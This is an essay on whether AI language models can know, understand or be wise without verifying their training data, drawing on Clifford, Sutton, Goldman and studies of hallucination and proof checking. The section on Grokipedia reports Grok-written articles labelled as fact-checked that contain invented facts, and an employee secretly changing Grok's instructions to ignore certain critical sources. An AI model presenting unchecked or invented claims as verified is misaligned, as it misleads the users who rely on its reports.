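# Can an AI system know truth from falsehood, or be wise, without verifying its data?

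## What the question asks and how a language model learns

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after learning from an enormous body of text. Such programs now answer questions about medicine, law, history and arithmetic. Most of what they tell users comes from what other people wrote, and the model did not see the events or measure the quantities itself. People are in much the same position more often than they notice. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone relies on the word of scientists, journalists and other experts. Philosophers call what one learns in this way testimony.

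Asking whether an AI system can tell truth from falsehood, or be wise, without verifying its data raises separate questions about knowledge, understanding and wisdom. A person can know many facts about engines without understanding how an engine works, and many people who understand engines are unwise in the rest of their lives. We therefore can't infer much about a system's understanding or wisdom from whether it has knowledge.

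### Knowledge, discrimination and verification

Knowledge here means knowing *that* something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes the traditional analysis, in which a person knows a claim when it is true, they believe it, and their belief has adequate support, which philosophers call justification. The truth condition excludes falsehoods no matter how firmly someone believes them, so nobody knows that 84 is a prime number. The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. If William convinces himself for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true, but he didn't know the coin would land tails.

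A person can be justified in believing something without ever having justified it. Most people have never tried to defend the belief that five plus five equals ten, and would struggle to, yet they know it. Nearly all philosophers in the field also now accept that the three conditions are not quite sufficient for knowledge. Dharmottara, an Indian philosopher writing around 770, imagined people who see a mirage on a hot day, walk to the spot and happen to find water there under a rock. They had a reason to believe there was water, and there was, but they were right by luck. As a working definition, then, someone knows a claim if they believe it, it is true, they have adequate support for it, and they are not right merely by luck. Most of the dispute is over what makes support adequate, so the definition leaves that open for now.

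Belief is hard to define for a program. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as believing a claim when it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. The paper applies several philosophers' definitions of knowledge to one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one fact, that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the fact, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore did not know the fact under a strict definition that requires consistency with everything else the model accepts. It did know the fact under a definition that requires a justification, because it could give correct reasons step by step, and under a looser, practical definition that requires the related beliefs to be right only most of the time. Whether the model knew the fact thus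 depended on the definition, though the strict one looks too strict, since many people would give the same three answers without much thought.

Experts divide along similar lines. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and asked whether language models know things now. Among the philosophers, 54% answered no and 11% yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. Both groups were more likely to say that such models could know things in principle. The survey dates from 2024, so its respondents were judging weaker models than today's.

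One way to avoid the problem of belief is to judge a model's output. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes treating a model's statements as claims to knowledge and asking what evidence the system had for them, without assuming it has a mind. "The capital of France is Paris" passes this test. "Your package arrives Tuesday" fails if the system had no access to the tracking data, even if the package does arrive on Tuesday. This policy is sensible for most purposes, because one can check whether a claim is true and what supports it without deciding whether programs have beliefs.

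Discrimination means accepting true claims and rejecting false ones at a rate better than chance. Anyone with a list of claims and an answer key can measure it. Discrimination requires less than knowledge does. A system that sorts 60% of such a list correctly discriminates, but it would be odd to say it knows any particular item. Verification means checking a claim against something other than its source, such as an observation, a calculation, a proof or an independent record. Reading the same article twice is not verification, and neither is finding a second article whose writer copied from the first.

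### Understanding and wisdom

Understanding is harder to acquire than knowledge of a fact. Someone can know that it is raining without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys accounts in which a person who understands a subject grasps how its parts depend on one another. In many of these accounts, the person can also apply that grasp to new cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Understanding also seems hard to pass on by testimony. You can learn that the next train leaves at 4:15 just by being told, but a teacher can explain diabetes perfectly and half the class may still not understand it. Some philosophers disagree and hold that a listener with the right background can gain understanding from testimony too. The dispute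 matters for a system that learns only from testimony.

This report's working definition of understanding a subject is grasping its connections well enough to handle new cases. No definition is generally accepted, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, focus on a model's internal workings. On their account, to call a model's performance understanding is to predict that researchers who examined the mechanisms behind it would find the kind of organisation that deserves trust. A good test score alone would not show this, because a model can score well by using shortcuts.

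Wisdom is the most demanding of the three ideas. According to Grossmann's *Wisdom* (2024), psychologists take it to involve sound judgment in complex situations, along with habits such as intellectual humility and considering other people's perspectives. Philosophers focus more on how to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) reports that theorists agree a wise person has a good grasp of how to live well, but disagree about whether that grasp is knowledge, understanding or justified belief. The philosopher Shane Ryan defends a further condition that is relevant to unchecked data. He holds that a wise person nearly always believes what is appropriate given the available evidence, and suspends belief when that is appropriate. Taken together, these accounts describe wisdom as good judgment about how to live, combined with a habit of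 believing only what one has grounds for. Wisdom does not require being right about everything. Few people would deny that Aristotle was wise, though later science overturned much of what he believed.

### How a language model gets its information

The first stage of a model's education is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, called a corpus. The model breaks text into words and fragments of words, and at each point gives every possible next piece a probability. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to make the actual text more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

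L = average of −log p(x) over the texts x in the corpus,

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text x. Suppose a document contains the words "Paris is in France". A model that gave "France" a probability of 0.9 at that point incurs a penalty of about 0.1 (with natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. Had the document read "Paris is in Spain", the same rule would have pushed the model towards "Spain". The formula has no term for truth.

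So pretraining checks only the prediction, and it does so against the document. Any check of the claim itself would have happened earlier, perhaps by the writer, an editor, or a developer deciding which documents to include. The corpus usually contains the sentence without any record of such a check. Kalai and colleagues take it as given that large corpora include errors and half-truths, and cite evidence that models reproduce some of them.

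Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The scorer may be a person comparing two answers, an answer key, or another language model using a written marking guide. How much verification this involves depends on the scorer. A person might look up a date given in an answer, or might verify nothing and simply prefer the answer that reads better. Even so, Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces some inherited errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

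The tests that developers use to compare finished models rely on a similar mix of checkers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests. Some have multiple-choice keys, and one runs the model's code to see whether it works. In four, a language model does at least some of the marking, and it sometimes accepts confident wrong answers.

The last chance to check comes when a user asks something. A model without tools has only what training left in its parameters, but many systems can also search the web, open documents or run a calculator. Marchal and colleagues describe research agents that carry out long searches by themselves, compare findings across several sources and backtrack when the sources conflict. Here the system itself does the checking, but the quality of the check is limited by how independent the sources are. Attackers can also plant false material where a system will retrieve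 it. According to Marchal and colleagues, developers' evaluations of these systems still mostly test whether an answer matches the retrieved text, but an answer can match its source word for word and still be false.

Some checks at this stage need no outside source. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered either two or three. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, one.

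### Three kinds of verification and three sample claims

Verification can mean checking the data before training, checking a claim when making it, or testing the claim by acting on the world. Acting takes the most work. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the example in a 2001 note of a book lying on a table. Anyone can report this in a few words, but a description of the experiences that would confirm it, such as how the book looks and feels when someone picks it up, soon becomes complicated. In a second essay, *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he adds that a system that relies on people to find its errors can grow only as large as people can monitor.

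Three claims illustrate these differences: Paris is in France, a certain private person was born on a certain day, and 37 + 15 = 52. The birth date appears once in the corpus, say in an obituary.

| Claim | Checking the data before training | Checking when making the claim | Acting on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Compare the documents with an atlas | Look it up | Go there |
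| A private person's birthday | Compare the obituary with the birth register | Search for a second record, which may not be online | Ask the family |
| 37 + 15 = 52 | Recalculate the sums in the corpus | Add again, or use a calculator | Count out 37 objects and then 15 more |

The effort needed to check a claim varies widely. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives several examples. Checking the answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with the answer key. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and checking whether a new diet is good for people in general would take years.

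The fact about Paris is easy for a model to learn because documents repeat it so often, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts of this sort. But relying on repeated testimony is a weakness, because popular misconceptions are repeated often too, and a thousand repetitions may all go back to one writer. A model can also get such a fact right in one wording and wrong in another. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and a reworded version of the same sentence with "Hamburg."

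But nothing else in the corpus implies the birthday, and 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one. A model that produces the right date may have retained it from the obituary or may have guessed, like William with his coin, and the reader can't tell which from the date alone. If the date in the obituary was a misprint, a model with a perfect memory would get the birthday wrong. Researchers call it hallucination when a model produces a plausible false date and presents it as fact.

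Anyone who can add can work out the sum without a witness. A model might have memorised it from a page of exercises, or might calculate it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic. As Queloz and Beckmann recount, the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One used stored sums to estimate a total of around 92, and the other used only the last digits to establish that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. By the same method, the answer to 37 + 15 would be a number near 50 that ends in 2. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, has more general machinery, in which a group of just 28 artificial neurons does ordinary addition and also works out which month comes six months after August. A model with machinery like that can correctly calculate a sum that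 appears nowhere in its corpus, which it could not do by recall alone. It can still go wrong if another mechanism in the model overrides the result.

Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that would handle all three claims without error. It has a list of questions with their answers and a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would say that Paris is in France if that were on its list, do the sum, and decline to give the birthday. Few people would call it wise or think that it understands geography. Whether it knows where Paris is depends on how much it matters that somebody else checked the list.

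Philosophers and AI researchers have given different answers to the larger question. One answer is that a system knows only what it can verify. Another, reliabilism, is that a belief can count as knowledge if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer has not checked it. A third is that wisdom lies in recognising the limits of what one knows.

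## The view that knowledge requires checking

The first answer is that a claim nobody has checked isn't knowledge, even if it turns out to be true. The best-known argument for a view of this kind is in *The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the English mathematician William K. Clifford. Clifford wrote about when people have a right to believe something, and so treated the justification that knowledge requires as a duty. More than a century later, Rich Sutton arrived at a similar rule for machines, but his reason was practical. If a system can't find its own errors, people will have to keep finding them.

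### Clifford's shipowner

Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He has heard doubts about whether she is seaworthy, and he considers paying for an overhaul. But he talks himself out of his worries by reasoning that she has come home from many voyages and that Providence will protect the families on board. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes that she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths despite his sincerity, because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had.

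Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship makes this voyage safely, and many more after it. The owner's belief is now true, but Clifford finds him just as guilty as before, and merely lucky that nobody found him out. Clifford judges him by how he came by the belief, which was settled before the ship left port. William was in the same position with his coin, except that no lives depended on him.

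Clifford blames the shipowner for his belief as well as for failing to have the ship inspected. The owner could have ordered an inspection while fully believing the ship was sound, but Clifford thinks that someone who is already convinced can't investigate fairly. He also thinks that each groundless belief makes the next one easier to accept, until the believer loses the habit of testing things. He therefore concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence. In his view, someone who is too busy to study the evidence should not hold the belief.

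The shipowner's case is weak support for the universal rule. The owner had specific reasons to doubt his ship, and an inspection could have settled the matter. His case shows that it is wrong to suppress a doubt one could resolve, but not that it is wrong to believe something one has no reason to doubt and no practical way to test, which describes much of what people learn from books. The rule also doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient, so someone can accept it in full and still think a good atlas is sufficient evidence for the location of Paris.

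In the second part of *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford concedes that nobody can personally test even a hundredth of what humanity knows, and he sets out when we may take another person's word. If a chemist describes how to make a certain substance, a listener who knows no chemistry may believe it, because the chemist has probably carried out the process, other chemists are watching for mistakes, and the listener could in principle repeat the work. An old whaler who reports that the ice is 300 feet thick all the way to the Pole deserves no such trust, however honest he is, because he had no means of measuring it. The story is no more credible if a whole nation repeats it, since Clifford considers anyone who passes on a statement without testing it "out of court".

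Clifford lets people believe what they haven't checked themselves, provided that somebody was in a position to know it and they have grounds for thinking so. This is a hard standard for a language model to meet. Its corpus may contain claims from people who could know them, like Clifford's chemist, and claims from people who could not, like his whaler, in much the same form, and pretraining treats them alike. By Clifford's standard, a model's repeating a claim adds no support beyond the word of whoever wrote the text. A user who relies on the model needs some way of tracing the claim back to a person who could have known.

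### Sutton's verification principle

In 2001 several large AI projects were paying people to enter facts about the world by hand. The best known was CYC, a database of everyday knowledge. Sutton thought such projects would always be brittle, and proposed the verification principle. It says that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. A database might contain the sentence "Birds have wings", but it could not check whether they do. If the entry was wrong or clashed with another, a person had to notice.

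Sutton's example of a better approach was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Many early chess programmers had written rules about which moves suit which positions, but there were too many kinds of position, the rules interfered with one another, and the programs needed constant repair. Deep Blue instead searched through sequences of moves and replies. It chose moves that the search had shown led to good positions, so nobody had to specify which moves were good.

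But Deep Blue checked only its choice of moves. It couldn't search to the end of the game, so wherever the search stopped it scored the position with a formula that people had tuned. If the formula overvalued bishops, Deep Blue would go on overvaluing them. The backgammon program TD-Gammon also assessed and improved its own scoring formula. It played against itself, compared each estimate of its chances with the estimate one move later and, at the end, with the result, and adjusted the formula to shrink the difference. Even then, programmers had supplied the rules that determine what each move does, which is easy for a board game and much harder elsewhere. One of Sutton's examples is predicting whether Leslie will be in her office if he takes a bagel there.

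In a companion note, Sutton (2001) describes what self-checking would mean for a robot. If a robot of the time identified something as a doorway and then couldn't get through it, it couldn't correct its mistake, because it had no test connecting the label to the outcome. A robot that recognises chairs by sight has the same defect if people must tell it which objects are chairs. But if it can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can improve its own idea of what one can sit on.

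Sutton has since applied the argument to programs that generate text and images. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* summarises a talk in which he divides discovery into producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. Generative models can do the first step. He argues that their good output usually owes its quality to the material they learned from, and that they can't tell whether anything new they produce is good, so a valuable new idea is as likely to be lost as a worthless one. A model with no way of testing its work might write one correct proof of an unproved theorem among a thousand wrong ones. Like the shipowner whose ship came home, it would have been right without having checked.

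Sutton's criticism is fairly narrow. He regards AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, which writes and runs programs, as capable of true discovery because they can test what they produce. He also accepts that imitation is useful for tasks such as summaries, where invention would be a fault. He explains convincingly why new claims need a test, but this gives little reason to deny that a model knows Paris is in France, since that requires no discovery. The 2001 argument applies more directly to established facts, but it mainly concerns what happens later, when a fact changes or someone has made an error and the system can't notice.

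### Why nobody can check everything

Every check relies on something else. Suppose someone doubts the birthday in the obituary and consults the register of births. The register depends on the clerk who filled it in and the parent who gave the clerk the date. A hospital record might confirm the date, but a nurse wrote that record, and the searcher relies on their own eyesight and memory throughout. Philosophers call this the regress problem. The chain of checks must go on for ever, come round in a circle, or stop at something nobody has checked. Nobody can complete an endless chain, and a circle seems to support nothing. In practice people stop, but that means giving up the demand that everything be checked.

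In the last part of *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford observes that a burnt child who dreads the fire trusts a memory of the burn and assumes that today's fire is like yesterday's. He thought we are entitled to assume that what we don't know is like what we do know. But nobody can verify that assumption without using it, and any test of memory relies on remembering the test.

A related puzzle is how to choose a method of checking. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, explains it with an image from Descartes, who compared our beliefs to a pile of apples. The bad ones infect the good ones, so we should throw the bad ones out. We know what to look for in apples, but we need a method for telling good beliefs from bad, and some methods are bad too. To find out whether a method works, we would have to see whether it picks out the true beliefs, which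 would require already knowing which beliefs are true.

Chisholm separates the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know it. A sceptic thinks we need the answer to each before we can answer the other, so we can answer neither. Those Chisholm calls "methodists" begin with a rule and count whatever passes it as knowledge. "Particularists", including Chisholm himself, begin with clear cases, such as the fact that this is a hand, and work out rules from those. He objects that methodists start from a sweeping rule without giving a reason for it, and that their rule may exclude things we do know. David Hume's rule that knowledge of the world must come from sensation left him unable to say he knew there were any physical objects.

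"Only checked claims count as knowledge" is a methodist's rule, and both objections apply to it. It is hard to imagine how anyone would check the rule itself. Applied strictly, it would also exclude the observations and memories that every check depends on. Chisholm prefers to trust the senses and memory until something about the occasion gives grounds for suspicion. He admits that none of the solutions is appealing, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* likewise finds that each seems to have a drawback. One drawback of Chisholm's is that fanatics are also very sure of their clear cases.

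Dropping the demand for checks altogether makes knowledge too easy. Suppose a driver believes whatever the fuel gauge shows, and each time concludes that the gauge was right. After a hundred readings, the driver has a perfect record for the gauge but has never looked in the tank. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that if we must know a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it, we return to the problem of the criterion and come close to scepticism.

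A weaker principle avoids these difficulties. A knower must be able to check some claims against something independent, and must change its view when a check goes against it, but need not have checked every claim. This avoids the regress because a check can stop at something that nobody currently has reason to doubt. The shipowner is still at fault under this principle, since he could have had his ship examined, and so is the driver, who could have looked in the tank.

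A language model with a search tool or a calculator can check some of its claims, but it usually can't correct itself permanently, so it does better on the first half of this principle than on the second. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton pointed out that large language models' parameters don't change while people use them. He said their knowledge stays correct because people did a lot of post-training and then froze the result. A model may therefore find its mistake while helping one user and repeat it with the next. Khurram Javed, Sutton's business partner, mentioned an exception, a code-completion model from the company Cursor that gets updates based on what thousands of users do, but the company makes those updates, not the model.

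Sutton and Javed have a stake in this argument, because their company, Oak Lab, aims to build systems that keep learning. One could answer them by treating the model and its developers as a single system that corrects itself whenever the developers find errors and release a new version. Scientists similarly depend on colleagues to catch their mistakes. But if the developers do all the checking, the system can't grow beyond what they can monitor, which was Sutton's earlier worry.

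### Cleaning the data before training

Checking every answer is slow. An alternative is to check the data once, before training. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok language model, proposed this in June 2025. According to Axios, he planned to have a new version of Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then to retrain on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much garbage.

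Grok faces the same difficulty as Descartes with his pile of apples. It has to recognise the bad ones, but much of its training came from the uncorrected text Musk was complaining about. If that text often repeats a falsehood, Grok may well have learned it, and could then leave the error in place or rewrite accurate documents to match it. Retraining on the rewritten text would remove evidence that might have exposed the mistake.

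Javed raises a similar objection to synthetic data, which developers generate artificially for training. Somebody has to decide which of it is good, and he thinks human experts currently do. His interviewer suggested that the training loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, could decide this. But a lower loss only means that the model predicts some chosen text better, and that text may contain falsehoods.

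An imperfect sorter can still improve a corpus, so the circle doesn't make cleaning useless. Much depends on what the sorter does with the claims it rejects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a model spots 80% of the false ones but also mistakes 5% of the true ones for errors.

- If it rewrites everything it rejects, it might correct 40 falsehoods and turn about 48 truths into falsehoods. The corpus then contains about 58 false claims, more than it started with.
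- If it only deletes what it rejects, 10 falsehoods remain among about 912 claims. The false share drops from 5% to about 1%, at the price of about 48 lost truths.

Deleting is therefore safer than rewriting in this example, and even a low rate of false alarms does a lot of damage when most of the claims were already true. Measuring the two error rates also requires comparing some of the model's verdicts with the facts. Asking the model again is not enough.

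Whoever runs the sorter can also influence what counts as an error. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions to make it ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said it was unauthorised.

It is unclear whether xAI ever retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus, but it did publicly try a similar method on a smaller scale with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia it launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 machine-written articles. *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) reports that, according to Musk, Grok takes a source such as a Wikipedia page, assesses what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites the page accordingly.

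In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's article about him against his memory of his own life, which Grok didn't have. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him. Grokipedia's article borrows heavily from it but runs to 5,600 words. It is labeled as fact-checked by Grok, yet Adair found 32 errors in it. He classed seven as pure inventions, including an award he never won. A second Grokipedia article merges him with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002.

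In this case, Grok started with a correct text and added mistakes. One biography is a tiny sample of a very large encyclopedia, and Adair credits Grok with finding details and context that Wikipedia often lacks. Still, the errors were obvious to the first reader with independent knowledge of the subject, and Grok's own fact-check had missed them.

Later corrections to Grokipedia often came from Grok as well. According to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), by February the chatbot was suggesting and approving most edits. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined more than 225,000 suggested edits and traced 57.8% of edit requests to xAI's automated editors. It found no sign that any article had changed since 24 April. As a test, DiResta and Robertson submitted the well-documented news that SpaceX had begun selling shares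 to the public, and Grokipedia didn't add it.

Adair reports that updates resumed in late September, so for about five months an encyclopedia of some six million articles had no working way to correct itself and failed even the weaker principle. Its errors could also spread through other AI systems. DiResta and Robertson mention a March analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in those systems' answers. Removing every error from the training text would not have solved every problem either, because Kalai and colleagues show that a model can make errors even after training on error-free text.

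### Where AI systems check their own work

Checking works much better when the checker doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Mathematics has such checkers in systems like Lean. The author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The popularity of a misconception has no effect on the result. Programmers have a looser check. They can run code on inputs for which they know the correct output, and an agent such as Claude Code can do the same, read the error message and try again.

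Developers also use such checks to score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. These are Sutton's three steps again. A failed check here leads to a lasting change in the model's parameters, which a check during a conversation usually does not. A calculator used for scoring would reject a wrong sum every time, however often the corpus repeated it.

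On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Fewer than one in ten therefore led to a posted result, so telling the successes from the failures, which a proof checker helps to do, was an essential part of the work.

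OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). A human reader can easily miss a plus where a minus belongs, especially in a long argument, but a proof checker stops at the error if the next step no longer follows.

About 45% of the papers, roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anyone can run the checker on the code and rely on the theorem without trusting OpenAI or following the argument. The other 400 or so may be just as correct, but somebody has to work through them to find out. Running the checker gives the reader the right to believe a proof, though it doesn't make the proof any more correct. Clifford would recognise the same difference between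 a shipowner who has his ship inspected and one whose uninspected ship happens to be safe.

Even these checks require some trust. A proof checker tests the theorem as someone typed it in, so a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal version means what it should. A program can pass every test and then fail on an input nobody thought to test. Users must also trust the checker itself, so here too the regress has to stop somewhere. But a proof checker applies fixed rules that other people can inspect, so it is a better place to stop than a model's confidence in its own answer.

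Most claims about the world have no checker of this kind. Sutton says this is because people know the rules of games and mathematics in advance, whereas elsewhere a system would first have to learn how the world works. He doubts that a simulation could make up for this, and gives the example of what another person is thinking. According to The Decoder, it is an open question how far systems with built-in checks can reach beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks. A forecast is eventually tested, but often too late to help the person who had to act on it. Advice about whether to leave a job may never get a clear test, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

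Past events also can't be checked directly, because nobody can rerun them. Clifford's example is the siege of Syracuse in the fifth century BC, which we know about from manuscripts of the historian Thucydides. We believe it happened partly because we assume that people seldom forge histories without a motive, and Clifford considered such inferences less secure than those of physics. The private person's birthday is also a past event, so a model that finds a second record of it is still relying on testimony.

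## The view that reliability is enough

People depend on testimony even for their own birthdays. Nobody remembers the date they were born, so they rely on their parents or a certificate. If knowing something required having checked it, hardly anyone would know their own age. The philosopher Karyn Freedman (2014) says the same of her family history: she witnessed none of the events and relies entirely on the say-so of others.

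Reliabilism allows people to know such things, even if they never checked them and couldn't defend them.

### Goldman's theory

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the theory its best-known form in his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, Goldman held that a belief is justified when the process that caused it usually produces true beliefs. Such processes include sight, memory and careful reasoning, but not guesswork or wishful thinking. He left the required success rate vague, though it can be lower than 100% and must be well above 50%.

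The cause of a belief matters because someone can have good evidence and ignore it. Suppose Arthur knows two facts that together imply a third, but he believes the third only because he hopes it is true. His evidence supports the belief but played no part in producing it, so the belief isn't justified. The belief of Clifford's shipowner is unjustified for a similar reason, since talking oneself out of a worry is a poor way to find out whether a ship is sound. Unlike Clifford, Goldman thinks people's beliefs can be justified when they use a good method without knowing that it is good.

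Reasoning needs its own rule, because even flawless reasoning can reach false conclusions from false premises. Goldman requires that the premises already be justified and that the reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly yields truths when it starts from truths. A chain of such beliefs has to begin with a process that doesn't depend on earlier beliefs, and perception is the obvious candidate. This is a problem for anything that learns from text, because a perfect copy of a corpus preserves its errors along with its truths. Copying is therefore conditionally reliable at best, and the justification has to come from the people who wrote the text.

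### Fake barns

Three years before that paper, Goldman argued in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) that knowing something involves telling it apart from the alternatives. In his main example, a man called Henry is driving through the countryside and pointing out the sights to his son. Henry has excellent eyesight, sees a barn in full view and correctly says that it is a barn. Most people would agree that he knows it is a barn.

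Now suppose the district is full of papier-mâché barns, which look exactly like real ones from the road but have no back walls or interiors. Henry has just arrived and hasn't passed any of them. The barn he is looking at is real, and his eyesight and evidence are the same as before. But if a fake had stood in that spot, he would have called it a barn too. Goldman expects most people to withdraw the claim that Henry knows, and he explains this by saying Henry can't distinguish the actual situation from a relevant alternative in which he is wrong.

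Henry has to rule out only the relevant alternatives. If he had to rule out every conceivable one, including dreams and demons, he could never know anything about the world around him. It was always possible that he was looking at a fake, but the presence of fakes makes that possibility worth taking seriously. Goldman doesn't say exactly which alternatives are relevant. He asks whether the fakes would still matter if they were all in Sweden, or if Sweden had once had a single fake that was now gone, and he leaves open whether such questions have one correct answer. People tend to count an alternative as relevant when it is likely in the circumstances.

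A person can also know something despite some weaknesses in their judgement. In Goldman's example, Oscar sees a dachshund and correctly believes it is a dog. He would also mistake a wolf for a dog, and wolves often visit the field he is in. Goldman thinks Oscar still knows that the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf looks nothing like it. On Goldman's view, Oscar would lack this knowledge only if he might have seen something that looked like the dachshund and wrongly believed it was a dog.

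Goldman's detailed analysis covers only perception, but the idea also applies to text. Few documents place Paris outside France, so a reader who learns its location from a document was unlikely to come across a false one instead. But a misprinted birthday in the obituary would look just like the correct one, and the reader would believe it too. If the newspaper often misprints dates, then by Goldman's standard the reader doesn't know the birthday even when the printed date is right.

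At the end of the paper, Goldman notes that people naturally say an automatic door "knows" someone is coming. The door responds differently when something is in front of it, though it would be absurd to say it has good reasons or adequate evidence. He accepts that this use of the word is a metaphor, but he takes it as a sign that our idea of knowledge grew out of telling things apart, as animals do with predators and prey. A critic could conclude instead that a theory on which doors come close to knowing things has left something out.

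### The same judge in different surroundings

A numerical example shows how much depends on surroundings. Imagine a judge, human or machine, who accepts 90% of the true claims it meets and rejects 90% of the false ones. If a share *p* of the claims are true, the proportion of accepted claims that are true is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

For a batch of 1,000 claims, this gives the following results.

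| True claims in the batch | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The judge is equally skilled in all three cases. But when only a tenth of the claims are true, false claims outnumber true ones nine to one, so a judge with a 10% error rate accepts as many falsehoods as truths. Only 50% of the accepted claims are then true, which is clearly too low for Goldman. A test on an evenly balanced list therefore doesn't show how far to trust the judge on lists with a different balance. A language model might do very well on questions about settled geography and much worse on rumours about yesterday's news, even if it were equally able to tell true from false in both.

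Some philosophers object to the idea that justification can depend on something the believer can't notice. They imagine a world in which a demon gives everybody false experiences that feel exactly like ours. The victims seem just as reasonable as we are, even though their senses are unreliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some reliabilists reply that we should judge a process by how well it works in normal conditions, or in our own world. Others accept that the beliefs are unjustified but don't blame the victims for holding them. The second reply fits the barn case better, because Henry has done nothing wrong there but still lacks knowledge.

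### Does trust have to be earned?

Philosophers largely agree that testimony can give us knowledge, and *Testimony* (Gelfert 2018) describes the debate as being about how and when it does.

Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown that what they report usually happened. Our trust should therefore vary with the record. It should drop when witnesses contradict each other, have something to gain, hesitate, or insist too strongly, and it should drop further when the event itself is unusual. A cautious listener will sometimes reject a true report. Hume defends an Indian prince who did so when he first heard about frost. The prince had never met anything like it, so he "reasoned justly".

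Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister and professor, replied in a book of 1764 that people have an inborn "principle of credulity", a disposition to believe what others tell them. In a passage quoted in *T. Reid's argument*, he says that if this trust came from reasoning and experience, it would have to grow as those grow. Instead, as *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* explains his view, children trust without limit and learn to resist that trust as they get older. This is a good argument about where trust comes from, but it doesn't prove that children are entitled to it. For that, Reid drew an analogy with the senses. We rely on our eyes until something gives us reason not to, and he thought we could treat other people's word the same way, since people are naturally inclined to tell the truth.

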